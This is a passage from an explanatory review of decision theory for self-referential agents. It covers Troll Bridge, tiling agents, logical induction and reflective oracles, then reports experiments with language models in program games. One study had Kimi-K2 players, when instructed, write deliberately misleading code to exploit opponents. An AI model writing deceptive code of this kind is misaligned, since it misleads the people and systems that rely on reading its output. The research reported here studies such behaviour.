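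An agent that weighs probabilities can also refuse to cross. If it thinks there is a 1% chance of an explosion, it values crossing at 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 10 = 9.8. Demski's agent follows a probabilistic chicken rule, which makes it take any action to which it assigns probability 0. Otherwise, it compares the expected payoffs given each action. The troll now blows up the bridge if the agent crosses because of the chicken rule. Suppose that PA proves B. The agent is certain of whatever PA proves, so it values crossing at −10. It could then cross only because of the chicken rule, and the troll would blow up the bridge. Löb's theorem again gives B. The agent refuses to cross even if an explosion would cost it only 0.000001, because it regards the explosion as certain.

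Demski considers exploration closely related to the chicken rule. He replaces "take any action you prove you won't take" with "take any action that has probability 0", then with "take any action that has a probability below ε", and finally with "take every action with probability ε". An exploring agent crosses in order to explore, not because crossing is a good idea, so the troll blows up the bridge in that case too.

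With the device from before, 1 makes the agent stay and 2 makes it cross. If its reasoning recommends crossing, it crosses safely on 198 numbers and blows up on one, so the expected payoff given crossing is (198 × 10 − 10) ÷ 199, or about 9.9. If its reasoning recommends staying, it crosses only when the device displays 2, so the expected payoff given crossing is −10. Each recommendation is correct if the agent adopts it. Löb's theorem leads to staying, by the same steps as in the other versions. This is the worse of the two consistent outcomes, whereas the theorem led to the better one with two FairBots.

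The quantum coin gives crossing a positive probability and a well-defined expected payoff, as it did for the actions in the five-and-ten problem. But the payoff of crossing depends on what the agent concludes, which wasn't true of the payoffs there. Experience doesn't correct the agent either, because once it has decided to stay, every crossing it observes ends in an explosion.

Demski also considers an exploring agent that uses logical induction, the method for assigning probabilities to unproved mathematical claims. Demski reports, without giving the proof, that this agent may cross for a long time, getting 10 on almost every crossing, then find the Löbian proof and stop. A simple learning program that does no logical reasoning can avoid this if it starts out expecting crossing to go well, because it then crosses, usually gets 10 and carries on. If it starts out pessimistic, it may never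 learn to cross, but Demski thinks there is nothing wrong with its reasoning, since every crossing it has tried went badly.

One reader thought the proof-based agent's reasoning was sane. To cross, the reader argued, the agent would have to prove that crossing is a good idea. That would amount to proving its own consistency, which only an inconsistent reasoner can do. Demski replied that a chess player considering an odd move should work out where it leads, without assuming that anyone who plays it must be mad and will play badly afterwards. Otherwise the reasoning can become circular, with the player rejecting a move only because it looks mad and thinking it mad only because they reject it.

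Other readers objected that an agent unsure of its logic doesn't need a proof in order to cross, only a favourable estimate. Demski answers that such an agent still believes a proof when it finds one, and so loses its uncertainty. An agent that doesn't fully believe what it proves can avoid this problem, because a proof of B no longer guarantees that it will stay. He finds this unsatisfying, since bringing the agent's beliefs closer to logic would make its decisions worse. He grants that such situations are rare and not high among his concerns, but he uses Troll Bridge to test theories of counterfactuals. Troll Bridge also creates a dilemma for anyone who relies on the chicken rule, because dropping the rule brings back spurious proofs, which are much more common than Troll Bridge situations.

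### Taylor's alternatives to logical counterfactuals

*Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* argues that an agent embedded in its environment needs counterpossibles, which are counterfactuals about something logically impossible. Kocurek's *Counterpossibles, FDT, and Artificial Agents* discusses functional decision theory, which says an agent should choose the action that would lead to the best results if its decision algorithm output it. A fixed program can produce only one of the outputs being compared, so the others are impossible.

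Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, doubts that a satisfactory account of such counterfactuals can exist, because reasoning about an incoherent world for long enough leads to a contradiction. She proposes two ways to do without these counterfactuals.

One approach is to deny that there is any fact about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. While it is deciding, the agent doesn't know what it will do, so it can use ordinary conditionals about each action. Once it knows its action, these conditionals become empty. What counts as possible therefore depends on how much a reasoner knows, and two reasoners may judge the same action differently. Agents that search for proofs already work roughly like this, so spurious proofs and Troll Bridge remain problems for them. Demski suggested using conditional probabilities instead, and treating them as basic rather than calculating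 them as ratios of other probabilities. He claims that an agent that does this could handle both problems.

Taylor came to prefer a different idea, which she calls policy-dependent source code. Suppose that a robot learns that its code is A and then takes the $5. If it had taken the $10, its code would have been something else, say B, so it would never have learned that its code was A. A robot with code B is possible. The spurious proof also no longer applies, because it relies on the fact that code A takes the $5, and a robot that considers taking the $10 supposes that it doesn't have code A. Taylor concludes that such an agent doesn't need the chicken rule. It explores only to improve its model of the world, not to make sense of its alternatives.

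Her proposal oddly makes the code a robot reads today depend on what it will do tomorrow. Demski asked why this was better than keeping the code fixed and imagining that it ran differently, since changing the code means explaining how the programmers came to write B. Taylor accepted that in the supposed world the programmers must have chosen differently, which eventually requires different initial conditions or random events, but she thought such a world could at least be coherent.

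Demski's main worry was that such a world might be too different from ours to guide a decision. Suppose a robot has faced the five-and-ten problem many times, and going left has always brought 10. To consider going right, it must imagine having code that goes right despite this experience. Perhaps robots like that exist mostly in worlds where going right brings 100. The robot would then go right, expecting 100, and get 5. Taylor replied that keeping the code fixed is stranger still, since one must imagine a perfect maximiser that picks the smaller payoff. If a robot goes right, she thinks it more plausible that it wants something else or isn't a maximiser.

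Demski admitted that he was "playing fast and loose" with how such an agent might reason, and Taylor said that her theory was not yet well worked out. She also accepted that Troll Bridge might still be a problem for it, depending on how the agent imagines its code being different. If the agent imagines that someone has added a special instruction to cross, it would be crossing for a stupid reason, and a troll could punish that.

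## Can an agent trust its own reasoning once proof gives way to probability?

An agent that acts more than once has to rely on conclusions it has not reached yet. It trusts its own later reasoning when it puts off a decision, and a successor's reasoning when it builds one to act for it. For an agent that acts only on proofs, Löb's theorem rules out much of this trust. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described the problem in a 2013 draft on "tiling" agents. In the reference entry *tiling agents*, an agent tiles if it creates similar or slightly better versions of itself, which do the same in turn.

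### The obstacle for agents that act on proofs

Suppose an agent takes an action only if it finds a proof in PA that the action will have a good result. It is considering whether to build a successor that follows the same rule. Let b be the sentence "the successor takes this particular action", and let G be "the result is good".

1. The agent must prove that whatever the successor does will have a good result, without knowing in advance what that will be.
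2. The agent does know the successor's rule. The successor takes the action only if PA proves b → G.
3. The agent therefore needs to prove □(b → G) → (b → G), or "if PA proves that this action has a good result, then it does".
4. That sentence has the form □P → P. By Löb's theorem, PA proves it only if PA also proves b → G.
5. So the agent can vouch for the successor's action only if PA already proves, without any appeal to trust, that the action has a good result.

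The agent would have to find a proof for each of the successor's options, which means doing the successor's work in advance. It can't approve the successor just because the two reason the same way.

The agent could approve a successor that uses a weaker system. If the agent's system is PA plus an axiom that PA's conclusions about such actions are true, it can trust a successor that uses PA alone. But that successor can only trust one with a still weaker system, so each generation accepts less mathematics than the one before. The problem arises even for an agent that never builds another agent, because its future self is also a successor.

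Limiting proof length doesn't help much. For any budget k, PA proves "if P has a proof of at most k symbols, then P", but checking every text of that length takes a proof far longer than k symbols. An agent could use such a proof to approve a successor with a much smaller budget than its own, so the budget would shrink with each generation, as the axioms did before. A single proof that covered every budget would again lead to a proof of P.

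Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013 that Löb's theorem does not hold for probabilistic reasoning. Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit him with this in *Understanding Trust*, but add that he didn't go on to prove that agents who reason probabilistically tile. The theorem's failure removes an argument against self-trust, but it doesn't give an agent any reason to trust itself.

### A margin of error

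Self-trust is a belief about one's own beliefs, and such beliefs easily lead to paradox. Alfred Tarski proved in 1936 that a consistent system with enough arithmetic can't define truth for its own sentences, because it could then express "this sentence is not true".

Probabilities seem to lead to the same problem. Let H be the sentence "the agent gives H a probability below ½", and suppose the agent knows its own probabilities exactly. If it gives H a probability below ½, then H is true and the agent knows this, so it should give H probability 1. If it gives H a probability of ½ or more, then H is false and the agent knows this, so it should give H probability 0. The agent therefore can't consistently give H any probability.

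Paul Christiano, Yudkowsky, Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a way out, which MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) describes as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem. (It is the logic that Kumar later used for Payor's lemma.) They add a symbol Pr to the language, which stands for the agent's own probabilities, and ask for slightly less than exact knowledge. For every sentence φ and all fractions a and b,

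if a < Pr(φ) < b, then the agent gives probability 1 to the sentence "a < Pr(φ) < b".

The agent then knows its own probabilities to within any margin, however small, but not exactly. For example, it gives H a probability of exactly ½ and is certain that this probability lies between 0.499999 and 0.500001. But it is unsure whether the probability is a tiny amount below ½, and gives that possibility a probability of ½. H is true exactly when its probability is below ½, so the agent's probability for H is consistent with the rest of its beliefs. A fixed-point theorem shows that one assignment of probabilities can satisfy the condition for all sentences at once.

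The condition needs a strict inequality (<) in its first half. One reader of *walkthrough of definability of truth* queried a version with ≤ there, which would bring back the paradox. Since Pr(H) is ½, we could take a to be ½ and b to be 1, and the agent would have to be certain that Pr(H) is above ½. It would then be certain that H is false, even though Pr(H) is ½.

This approach no longer requires exact self-knowledge, but the agent is still ideal. The fixed-point theorem shows that a suitable assignment exists but gives no way to calculate it. According to *reflective probability distributions and standard models of arithmetic*, every assignment of this kind gives all its weight to worlds that contain non-standard numbers. H gives an idea of why. In a world where H is true, Pr(H) is below ½ by less than any ordinary fraction, so one divided by that gap is larger than every ordinary number.

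A more serious limitation is that the agent can't fully believe the condition, although we can state it from outside as a fact about the agent. The agent would have to believe it to rely on its own probabilities, or on those of a successor with the same design. *reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence* shows that if we write the condition in the agent's own language and add the claim that the agent's probabilities are coherent, the agent must give the combination probability 0. The agent knows its own probabilities to within any margin but can't believe, in this form, that it does, so part of the old obstacle survives the move to probability.

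### Logical induction

A logical inductor is computable in principle, unlike the assignment that Christiano and his co-authors proved to exist. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes a reasoner that gives probabilities to sentences and revises them every day, while a slow process supplies it with theorems. For example, on day n the process might supply every theorem PA can prove in at most n characters. The reasoner should give high probabilities to true sentences long before their proofs arrive.

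"Logical Induction" defines good reasoning by analogy with a stock market. A share in the sentence φ pays $1 if φ is true and nothing if it is false. If the reasoner gives φ a probability of 0.75, it will buy or sell shares in φ at 75 cents. A trader is a strategy for buying and selling, which may depend on all the prices so far. A trader is efficient if the time needed to work out its trades for day n grows no faster than a polynomial in n. It exploits the market if it risks only a limited amount of money but its profits can grow without limit. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no efficient trader exploits its prices.

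This forces the reasoner to learn. Suppose it always prices a share in the sentence "the nth digit of π is a 7" at 20 cents. About one digit in ten seems to be a 7, so a trader who sold one share for each digit would receive 20 cents each time and pay out $1 about one time in ten, gaining an average of 10 cents a share. The price therefore has to move towards 10 cents, unless there is a quick way to predict the digits. Another trader might compare the prices of φ and "not not φ", buy the cheaper one and sell the more expensive one. That keeps the two prices close together, even though nobody has told the reasoner that the sentences are equivalent.

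Older arguments of this type require that no bookmaker can make a sure profit from the reasoner. This is far too strict, because a bookmaker can always profit by knowing a theorem that the reasoner doesn't. Only a reasoner that knew every logical consequence of its beliefs would be safe. Limiting the traders' computing time removes the need to know every consequence.

A market also has to handle sentences like H, such as "the price of this sentence today is below 50 cents". If a trader could buy below 50 cents and sell at 50 cents or more, it would trade at every price. Garrabrant and colleagues therefore require trades to change continuously with prices. A trader that buys at 49 cents and sells at 51 must then do neither at some price in between. This in effect limits the precision with which traders can respond to prices, which is the same remedy as the margin of error in the earlier logic.

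The self-trust theorem describes how the inductor's current probabilities depend on what it supposes about its later ones. If it supposes that it will give φ a probability above p on some stated later day, then its probability for φ today, under that supposition, is at least p or very nearly. For example, an inductor might give a conjecture 60% today, but about 90% or more on the supposition that it will give the conjecture more than 90% next year. The theorem covers an endless series of such questions, one for each day, and the error shrinks to zero as the series goes on. It also treats "above p" as a matter of degree when the later probability is very close to p.

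The agent that acts on proofs could not in general accept "if my successor proves P, then P", but an inductor comes to accept a similar principle, "if I later find φ likely, φ is likely". *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2017) describes this as the inductor's strong trust in its own reasoning process.

Inductors also come to trust PA, though not completely. For any computable function f, however fast it grows, the probability an inductor assigns on day n to PA having no contradiction of up to f(n) symbols approaches 1 as n increases. Several of the undecided games between proof-limited programs depend on how long PA's proof of a sentence like this has to be, but an inductor can come to believe the sentence without any proof. Inductors learn to reject inconsistent theories, often long before they could find the contradiction,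 so they are not simply assuming that every theory is consistent until someone refutes it. An inductor never becomes certain that PA has no contradiction of any length, because PA does not exclude a non-standard number that encodes one.

Nobody could use the known algorithm in practice, and Garrabrant and colleagues, who devised it, call it "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". Each day it takes more possible traders into account, combines their trades into those of a single "supertrader", and looks for prices at which the supertrader would not trade. Of the 17 properties they list as desirable in such a reasoner, the algorithm has the first 12, but it isn't efficient and doesn't select which questions to work on. Its guarantees also apply only in the long run, so its early probabilities can be almost anything. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*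 (2020) adds that the theory gives no useful estimate of how much computation a reasoner needs for a given task.

Logical induction does not assume unlimited knowledge of logic, and it replaces an uncomputable ideal with a computable one. It still requires enormous computing power and unlimited time to learn. It is also only a theory of belief, so an agent still needs a way to turn its beliefs into choices. The Troll Bridge problem suggests that an agent that trusts its own proofs can make some choices worse.

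### Predicting a machine that does the opposite

*Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) explains how equally capable agents can predict each other by consulting a shared device called a reflective oracle. Suppose, for simplicity, that every program outputs either 0 or 1. An agent can ask the oracle whether a program M outputs 1 with a probability above p, and M may itself consult the oracle. The oracle must answer yes if the probability is above p and no if it is below. If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer at random.

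The obvious way for an agent to defeat a predictor is to ask for a prediction of its own action and then do the opposite. Let D be a program that asks a predictor whether D outputs 1 with probability above ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the predictor always gives the same answer, that answer is wrong. Suppose instead that it answers yes with probability q, so that D outputs 1 with probability 1 − q.

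- If q is below ½, D outputs 1 with a probability above ½. The device must then always answer yes, so q is 1, which is a contradiction.
- If q is above ½, D outputs 1 with a probability below ½. The device must then always answer no, so q is 0, which is also a contradiction.
- If q is exactly ½, D outputs 1 with a probability of exactly ½. Both answers are then allowed, and nothing goes wrong.

Agents that share a reflective oracle can treat each other as ordinary parts of the environment and predict each other without paradox, even when each is reasoning about the others. Fallenstein and her co-authors use such agents as a foundation for classical game theory. The agents follow causal decision theory, so they defect in the Prisoner's Dilemma and get 1 each, whereas two FairBots, which cooperate because of Löb's theorem, would get 2 each.

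An agent with the oracle could also find out, without proving □P → P, how likely a successor is to bring about a good result. But, like an exact simulation of the successor, the oracle avoids the obstacle to self-trust without explaining how one reasoner can trust another whose conclusions it can't foresee.

No ordinary program can be a reflective oracle. At best, a program can compute one in the limit, by repeatedly revising its answer so that it approaches the right value, though we can't tell how close it is at any stage. *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), by Wyeth and co-authors, uses the fact that some reflective oracles, but not all, can be computed this way.

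The paper applies them to players who learn about each other during a game. A standard difficulty is that a player's initial beliefs may give no probability to the other player's actual strategy. If player 1 considers only simple strategies, player 2's best way of learning about player 1 may be too complicated to be one of them. Wyeth and co-authors avoid this by constructing a set of strategies that contains the players' own best responses. Each player's initial beliefs then give some probability to the others' actual strategies, which is called a "grain of truth". The players can learn from each other's habits, for instance by choosing paper against someone who has usually chosen rock, and they end up close to a Nash equilibrium.

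This weakens the requirement for an uncomputable device, but there is no point at which the players can stop calculating. They must also share an oracle. The paper describes this assumption as critical and hard to justify, and calls a real-world counterpart "at least distantly plausible".

### Hypotheses that have to keep their promises

Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023), in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*, build a theory of choice that doesn't assume the agent knows all logical truths. The agent faces an endless series of decisions and considers hypotheses, each of which recommends an option and predicts its payoff. The agent must test every efficiently computable hypothesis infinitely often and follow those whose predictions of high payoffs prove correct. Its own payoff estimates must not be too high on average in the long run.

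The five-and-ten problem shows how the requirements work together. One hypothesis recommends taking the $10 and promises a payoff of 10. The agent gets that payoff every time it tests the hypothesis, so it can't keep expecting less than about 10. It also can't expect 10 and keep taking the $5, because its estimates would then be too high. It therefore takes the $10 almost every time. A spurious proof that the $10 brings nothing would not mislead the agent for long, because it judges options by what happened when it tried them.

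Testing false hypotheses need not cost much. Suppose a false hypothesis recommends taking the $5 and promises $11, and the agent tests it on days 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. In the first million days, the agent runs 20 tests and loses $5 on each. The total loss is $100, or a hundredth of a cent per day, far less than the two and a half cents per day that steady exploration cost the agent with the quantum device.

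Oesterheld and colleagues prove a folk theorem about the strategies that several such agents can settle on when they interact. Folk theorems typically allow many outcomes, as Tennenholtz's does for programs that compare their source files. In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, learning would then make cooperation possible but not guaranteed, whereas two FairBots with large enough budgets are certain to cooperate.

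Under this theory, an agent does not need to know in advance what follows from every option, and the theory comes closer than the other approaches to meeting Kosoy's requirements for a theory of learning agents. But its guarantees again concern the long run, and they assume that the agent can try things without lasting harm. In a world with traps, a single test of a bad hypothesis might ruin everything that follows.

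### Would the agent leave itself alone?

None of these theories by itself shows that an agent would keep its own design if it could change it. Demski and colleagues study this question for agents that follow updateless decision theory and maximise expected payoff. They assume that the world is fair, meaning that payoffs depend on what an agent does and not on how it came to do it.

Their first theorem is about an agent that chooses its whole policy at once, including a response to every situation it might meet. Any plan that includes rewriting its own code has an equivalent plan in which the agent behaves as the rewritten code would. In a fair world the two plans have the same payoff, so the agent never strictly prefers to rewrite itself. Demski and colleagues find this unsatisfying because the agent has already decided everything, so there is no later reasoning for it to trust.

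A more realistic agent decides each response separately, when it needs to. Self-trust can then fail in a new way, through the agent's doubt about its own choices at other times rather than through a logical paradox. Suppose the agent must press a red or a green button, then loses its memory of the choice and must choose again, knowing that this is the second time. It gets $10 if it presses green both times, $5 if it presses red both times, and nothing otherwise. If it thinks there is a probability r that its other choice is red, and treats that choice as fixed, it expects 5r dollars from red and 10(1 − r) from green. Red looks better whenever r is above ⅔. Such an agent could keep pressing red and get $5, when altering itself to press green would get it $10.

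Demski and colleagues therefore assume that the agent faces no coordination problems like this one. With some further assumptions, they prove that the agent does not prefer to change itself in any way, even though it doesn't know which actions it will choose later, only that it will choose them by its usual rule. The agent in Yudkowsky and Herreshoff's argument could not trust itself in this way.

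The further assumptions are strong. Each self-modification may change only one response. Before the agent knows which later action will be best, it must know that action's value or overestimate it. Demski and colleagues compare this to knowing how good your next chess move will be before you have found it. The proof also requires the agent to calculate expectations about its own expectations. The logic with the margin of error could make sense of these, but nobody can compute it.

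Logical induction doesn't yet work for an updateless agent, though it looks like the natural replacement. Such an agent has to plan over all the states of belief it might later reach. On any given day, an inductor gives probabilities to finitely many sentences, and a sentence that listed all those probabilities would be far longer than any of those sentences. The agent therefore has no probabilities for its own possible states of belief. The inductor's earliest beliefs are also nearly arbitrary, which makes them a poor basis for planning. Demski and colleagues sketch possible repairs, one of them based on unpublished work by Sam Eisenstat, but offer them as conjectures.

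A later, unreviewed note, *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, claims to remove the assumption about chess moves. If the agent misjudges the value of its best later action by at most some amount, rewriting itself can look better than staying as it is by at most that same amount. The note then applies this to the type of agent Oesterheld and colleagues describe, whose errors average out to zero over a long series of decisions. Such an agent's average preference for rewriting itself would therefore also shrink to zero, although it might still be large on a particular occasion.

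Even this version needs an assumption about how the agent's choices relate to one another. Suppose action A yields a utility of 0.9 or 0.2, depending on what the agent does later, and action B yields 0.8 or 0.1. A is better by 0.1 whatever the later choice. But if the agent believes that A goes with the bad later choice and B with the good one, it expects 0.2 from A and 0.8 from B, so it takes B. The note's main theorem rules out such beliefs by assuming that the probabilities of later choices don't depend on the present one. The note proposes dropping this assumption if the agent commits to exploring. But an agent can't try out a permanent change to itself and then go back, so Demski and colleagues expect that even the most realistic theorems will have to restrict such changes.

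## Do language models and other real programs behave as the theorems say?

A theorem can establish what FairBot would do without anyone running it. People have also written programs, at first by hand and more recently with language models, that read or simulate each other, and have played them against one another. When two such programs cooperate, each may have inferred from the other's code that it will cooperate too. But a language model may instead be repeating behaviour it learned in training, or two players may make the same choice merely because they are similar.

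### The LessWrong tournaments

In 2013 a LessWrong contributor invited readers to submit programs to a Prisoner's Dilemma tournament, which drew 21 entries. Each pair of programs played one round, and each program received its opponent's source code and had ten seconds to choose. According to *Prisoner’s dilemma tournament results*, the top three all ignored the opponent's code and acted at random, and the winner was more likely to defect than to cooperate.

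This ranking depended heavily on luck. Three identical entries that always cooperate scored 24, 26 and 28. When one reader ran the tournament another 100 times and averaged the scores, the three random programs came third, sixth and seventh. The two new leaders were hardly more cooperative. In the original run, one had cooperated with only three opponents and the other with none.

The new winner cooperated with the three programs that always cooperate. Against every other program, it waited nine seconds and then defected, so an opponent that simulated it without a timer could run out of time and score 0 instead of 1. The runner-up copied what its opponent would do, but only if the opponent passed a test of how the opponent handled source code. The runner-up's author had expected many more programs like it and many more cooperative matches.

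None of the entrants seem to have used proofs. Those who explained their programs mention simulation, imitation and searching the opponent's code for particular words. One program cooperated with the runner-up because the runner-up's code contained the word "quine", the usual term for a program that outputs its own source. The same program would have cooperated with a program that always defects, because the defector's code contained none of the words it looked for. FairBot(k) could not have competed, since ten seconds is far too short for its search.

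In a second tournament, in 2014, eleven programs played a Prisoner's Dilemma of 100 rounds. The programs could run each other but could not read each other's code, so they could not prove anything about it. The same three programs tied for first place in 963 of 1,000 repetitions. All three simulated the opponent to find out whether it would punish a defection, and generally cooperated if it would.

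Simulation helped mainly in the last few rounds. Tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, can't punish a defection in the final round because no round follows. A program that simulates the final round can foresee the defection and defect first, which removes the incentive to defect. The simulations end because each one concerns a later round, whereas the ε-grounded FairBot relies on chance to stop its simulations. One of the winning programmers thought plain tit for tat would have done about as well. If so, most of the cooperation came from playing many rounds, and access to the opponent's program added little.

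### Can language models tell what a program will do?

FairBot's search is infeasible, but a language model might reach the same conclusions by reading the code as a programmer would. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, tested this on 239 strategies from a public library for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each model read a strategy's source code and predicted whether it would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates. In one version, random strings replaced all the names in the code, so a model could not recognise tit for tat by name.

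| Model | Correct, original code | Correct, scrambled names |
|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 87.6% | 84.2% |
| Kimi K2 | 86.7% | 83.0% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 86.3% | 81.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 85.1% | 83.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 (7B) | 75.1% | 65.6% |

The models in the table either reason at length by default or were told to think step by step. Mistral Small got 40.2% right without that instruction, which is worse than tossing a coin, and 79.7% with it. Scrambling the names lowered the better models' scores by only a few percentage points, so they were mostly following the logic of the code. They did worse on strategies that act at random.

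These models are more than a year old, and newer ones would probably score higher. The choice of opponent is a more important limitation. Working out how a program treats an opponent that always cooperates is similar to PrudentBot's check on how its opponent treats DefectBot, and neither involves any circularity. The surprising theorems are about programs whose behaviour depends on what the reader of the code will do, and this test contains no such case.

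Cooperation could survive the errors of a model with 88% accuracy, even though the model's answers are not proofs. Suppose that a program asks a model whether its opponent will cooperate, and cooperates if the answer is yes. The program's action matches the opponent's whenever the model is right, so by the earlier calculation about matching actions, the opponent does better to cooperate if the model is right more than 75% of the time. At 88%, the opponent averages 1.76 by cooperating and 1.24 by defecting. This assumes that nobody has written the opponent's code to mislead the model, which a player with something to gain might well do.

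Another experiment tested whether models can use what they know about a program. In *GENSTRAT*, Shadarevian, Ghods and colleagues (2026) generated new betting games, similar to simple forms of poker, so that models could not have memorised how to play them. They had three language models write complete strategies as programs. Other models then played against these programs, with a full description of the program's moves in some matches and without it in others.

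On identical deals, the description improved the models' results by about 0.72 chips per game (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 1.30). For five of the games, Shadarevian and colleagues calculated the best possible response to each program and scored the models from 0 (the worst response) to 1 (the best). With the description, GPT-5.4 rose from 0.81 to 1.02 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 0.71 to 1.01. Scores slightly above 1 are due to sampling error. Llama 3.3 70B, the weakest model, scored 0.53 with and without the description.

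Habit can't explain the improvement, because the same models played the same deals and only the description differed. So the stronger models reason about an opponent's program when they have a description of it. But one player's gain in these games is the other's loss, so the players had no reason to cooperate. The programs also had no information about the models they played.

### What models write when their code is visible

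Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also had a language model write programs that can read each other, using Kimi-K2 for every player. A match had ten stages. In each stage, both players submitted a Python program, and the two programs received each other's code and played a ten-round game. Before writing its next program, each player saw the opponent's previous code and the results so far.

One game was the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, with payoffs of 5 for defecting against a cooperator, 3 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 0 for cooperating against a defector. In the other, the Coin Game, two players move around a grid where coins of two colours appear. A player gains 1 point for collecting a coin of its own colour and loses 2 when the opponent takes one. A player cooperates by leaving the other player's coins alone.

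Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner told some players only to maximise their score, others to maximise it without deceiving or exploiting the opponent, and a third group to use deception where it helped, including code that looked different from what it did. They ran each pairing ten times and used another model, GPT-4o, to classify the programs.

The instructions clearly affected the code. Players with the cooperative instruction mostly wrote defences against the opponent's previous program, and sometimes copied parts of it. Players with the deceptive instruction tried to exploit the opponent most often, and only they regularly wrote code intended to mislead. One of them tried each possible move in the Coin Game, simulated a greedy opponent's reply and picked the move with the best result. But deception gave them no substantial advantage over their opponents. Players of all kinds generally did best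 when paired with a cooperative player, and the cooperative players lost something to the others, but not much.

The programs read their opponent's code much less than one might expect. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner traced how far the opponent's code influenced each program's calculations, and found that this influence was greatest in the first stage and then dropped sharply. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, the programs became simpler from stage to stage as the players settled on variants of tit for tat, which responds to the opponent's moves and does not depend on the opponent's code.

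The players did respond to their opponents' code, but between stages, when they wrote new programs. GPT-4o judged only 9.9% of the later programs to be unrelated to the opponent's previous one. So Kimi-K2 studied its opponent's code, but the programs it then wrote mostly did not. This is sensible in a repeated game, where tit for tat is simple and hard to exploit. Tit for tat is also a familiar explanation for the cooperation, because it sustains cooperation between players who know nothing about each other's code.

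Training probably had an influence too. Tit for tat is very common in published work on the Prisoner's Dilemma, and Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner acknowledge that such texts may have affected what the model wrote. The Coin Game has no such well-known solution, and cooperation did worse there. When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner simulated a population in which more successful types spread, the pure score-maximisers took over in the Coin Game. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, all-cooperative and all-deceptive populations were both stable.

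Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner describe these outcomes as approximate program equilibria. In a program equilibrium, no player could do better by switching to any other program, but the simulation compares only three instructions, and nobody searched for a better program. They also mention a 2020 study by Adrian Hutter in which learning agents that could see each other's strategies did not settle on cooperation. Seeing each other's code does not seem to be enough to make players cooperate, at least when they find their strategies by trial and error.

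### A language model as the interpreter

Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving*, use a language model's reading of code in a learning method. Most learning agents are neural networks, and one network can make little use of another's millions of parameters, so Lin and colleagues write each agent's strategy as source code. A language model reads the opponent's code, writes a program in response, and revises it using the payoffs from trial games and the results of tests that check whether the program runs. The players take turns, each responding to the other's latest program. Lin and colleagues present this as a relaxation of FairBot's requirement for a proof, since the model only has to judge what the opponent's code does.

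The reported successes are on several standard coordination games and on a task in which agents gather food together on a grid. In coordination games the players do well by matching each other, so they have little or no temptation to betray. These results therefore do not show that the method would lead to cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The outcome there would probably depend heavily on the starting programs. Defecting is the best response both to a program that always cooperates and to one that always defects. Cooperating is the better choice only if the other player already has a conditional program, such as FairBot.

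Glass (2026), in *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game*, replaces programs with short documents in English, arguing that a program adds nothing if it merely sends its opponent's source to an AI for analysis. One player, the dictator, has a sum of money and must either split it equally or keep it all. A language model reads both players' documents and decides what the dictator's strategy implies. The players then swap roles. Glass converts money into utility with a logarithm, so sharing lowers the dictator's utility by 0.68 and raises the recipient's by 3.43.

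He compared nine strategies, and Claude Opus 4.6 judged all 81 combinations, including each strategy against itself. A strategy called Mirror came first with 59.1 points. It shares if and only if the recipient would share with it, which makes it an English version of FairBot. A strategy that always shares came eighth with 48.1, and one that always takes came last with 40.4.

Mirror's result against itself is the closest these experiments come to the theorem about two FairBots. Mirror's document is consistent with both players sharing or both taking, since either way each player's choice is right given the other's. Löb's theorem shows that two FairBots cooperate, because each searches for a proof of cooperation. Mirror's document does not mention proof or say what to do in case of doubt, so the judge had to choose between the outcomes, and it chose sharing. Glass calls this "a disposition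 of the arena, not a property of any strategy".

This disposition could easily come from training, since developers generally train language models to be helpful and agreeable. It could also fit Critch's conjecture that neural networks settle on the same fixed points as proof systems. The test proposed earlier would help tell these explanations apart. It would need a document instructing the dictator to share unless the dictator can establish that the recipient would take, because two programs of that kind defect against each other. None of the nine strategies has this form.

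The same model judged both sides of every match, which might have made its decisions fit together better than those of two separate players. Glass therefore repeated the judgements with GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, which agreed with the original on 79 and 78 of the 81 decisions respectively. (An older Claude model made eight of Fable's decisions because Fable's safety filters had blocked them by mistake.) So players with different interpreters would probably reach much the same results, just as two FairBots can cooperate while searching for proofs in different formal systems. But all three models have had similar training, so either reasoning or habit could explain their agreement.

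The tournament also bears on whether it is a mistake to cooperate with an unconditional cooperator, as FairBot does. The second-place strategy, Cooperation coalition, takes from defectors and from anyone who shares with defectors, including the unconditional sharer. This gained it 0.68 points from each of five opponents. But another strategy, Chivalry, treats each opponent as that opponent would treat an unconditional sharer, so it took from Cooperation coalition. That lost Cooperation coalition 3.43 points, and it finished 0.05 points behind Mirror. Oesterheld had defended cooperation with CooperateBot by imagining an opponent of this kind. In a group without Chivalry, exploiting the unconditional sharer would have produced a net gain.

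### Do language models randomise?

Several results about programs that simulate each other depend on the programs acting at random with a fixed probability. Equilibrium play in poker-like games requires this too, because an opponent can exploit a player who always or never bluffs with a certain hand. Shadarevian and colleagues calculated exact equilibria for 27 of their games and had ten language models play against the equilibrium strategies.

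The five strongest models broke even, with an average result of −0.004 chips per deal. But the models typically did not randomise as the equilibrium requires, and the strongest almost always gave the same answer in the same situation. Against an opponent who plays the equilibrium strategy, a player loses nothing by always choosing the same one of the actions that the equilibrium mixes, because they all bring the same average payoff.

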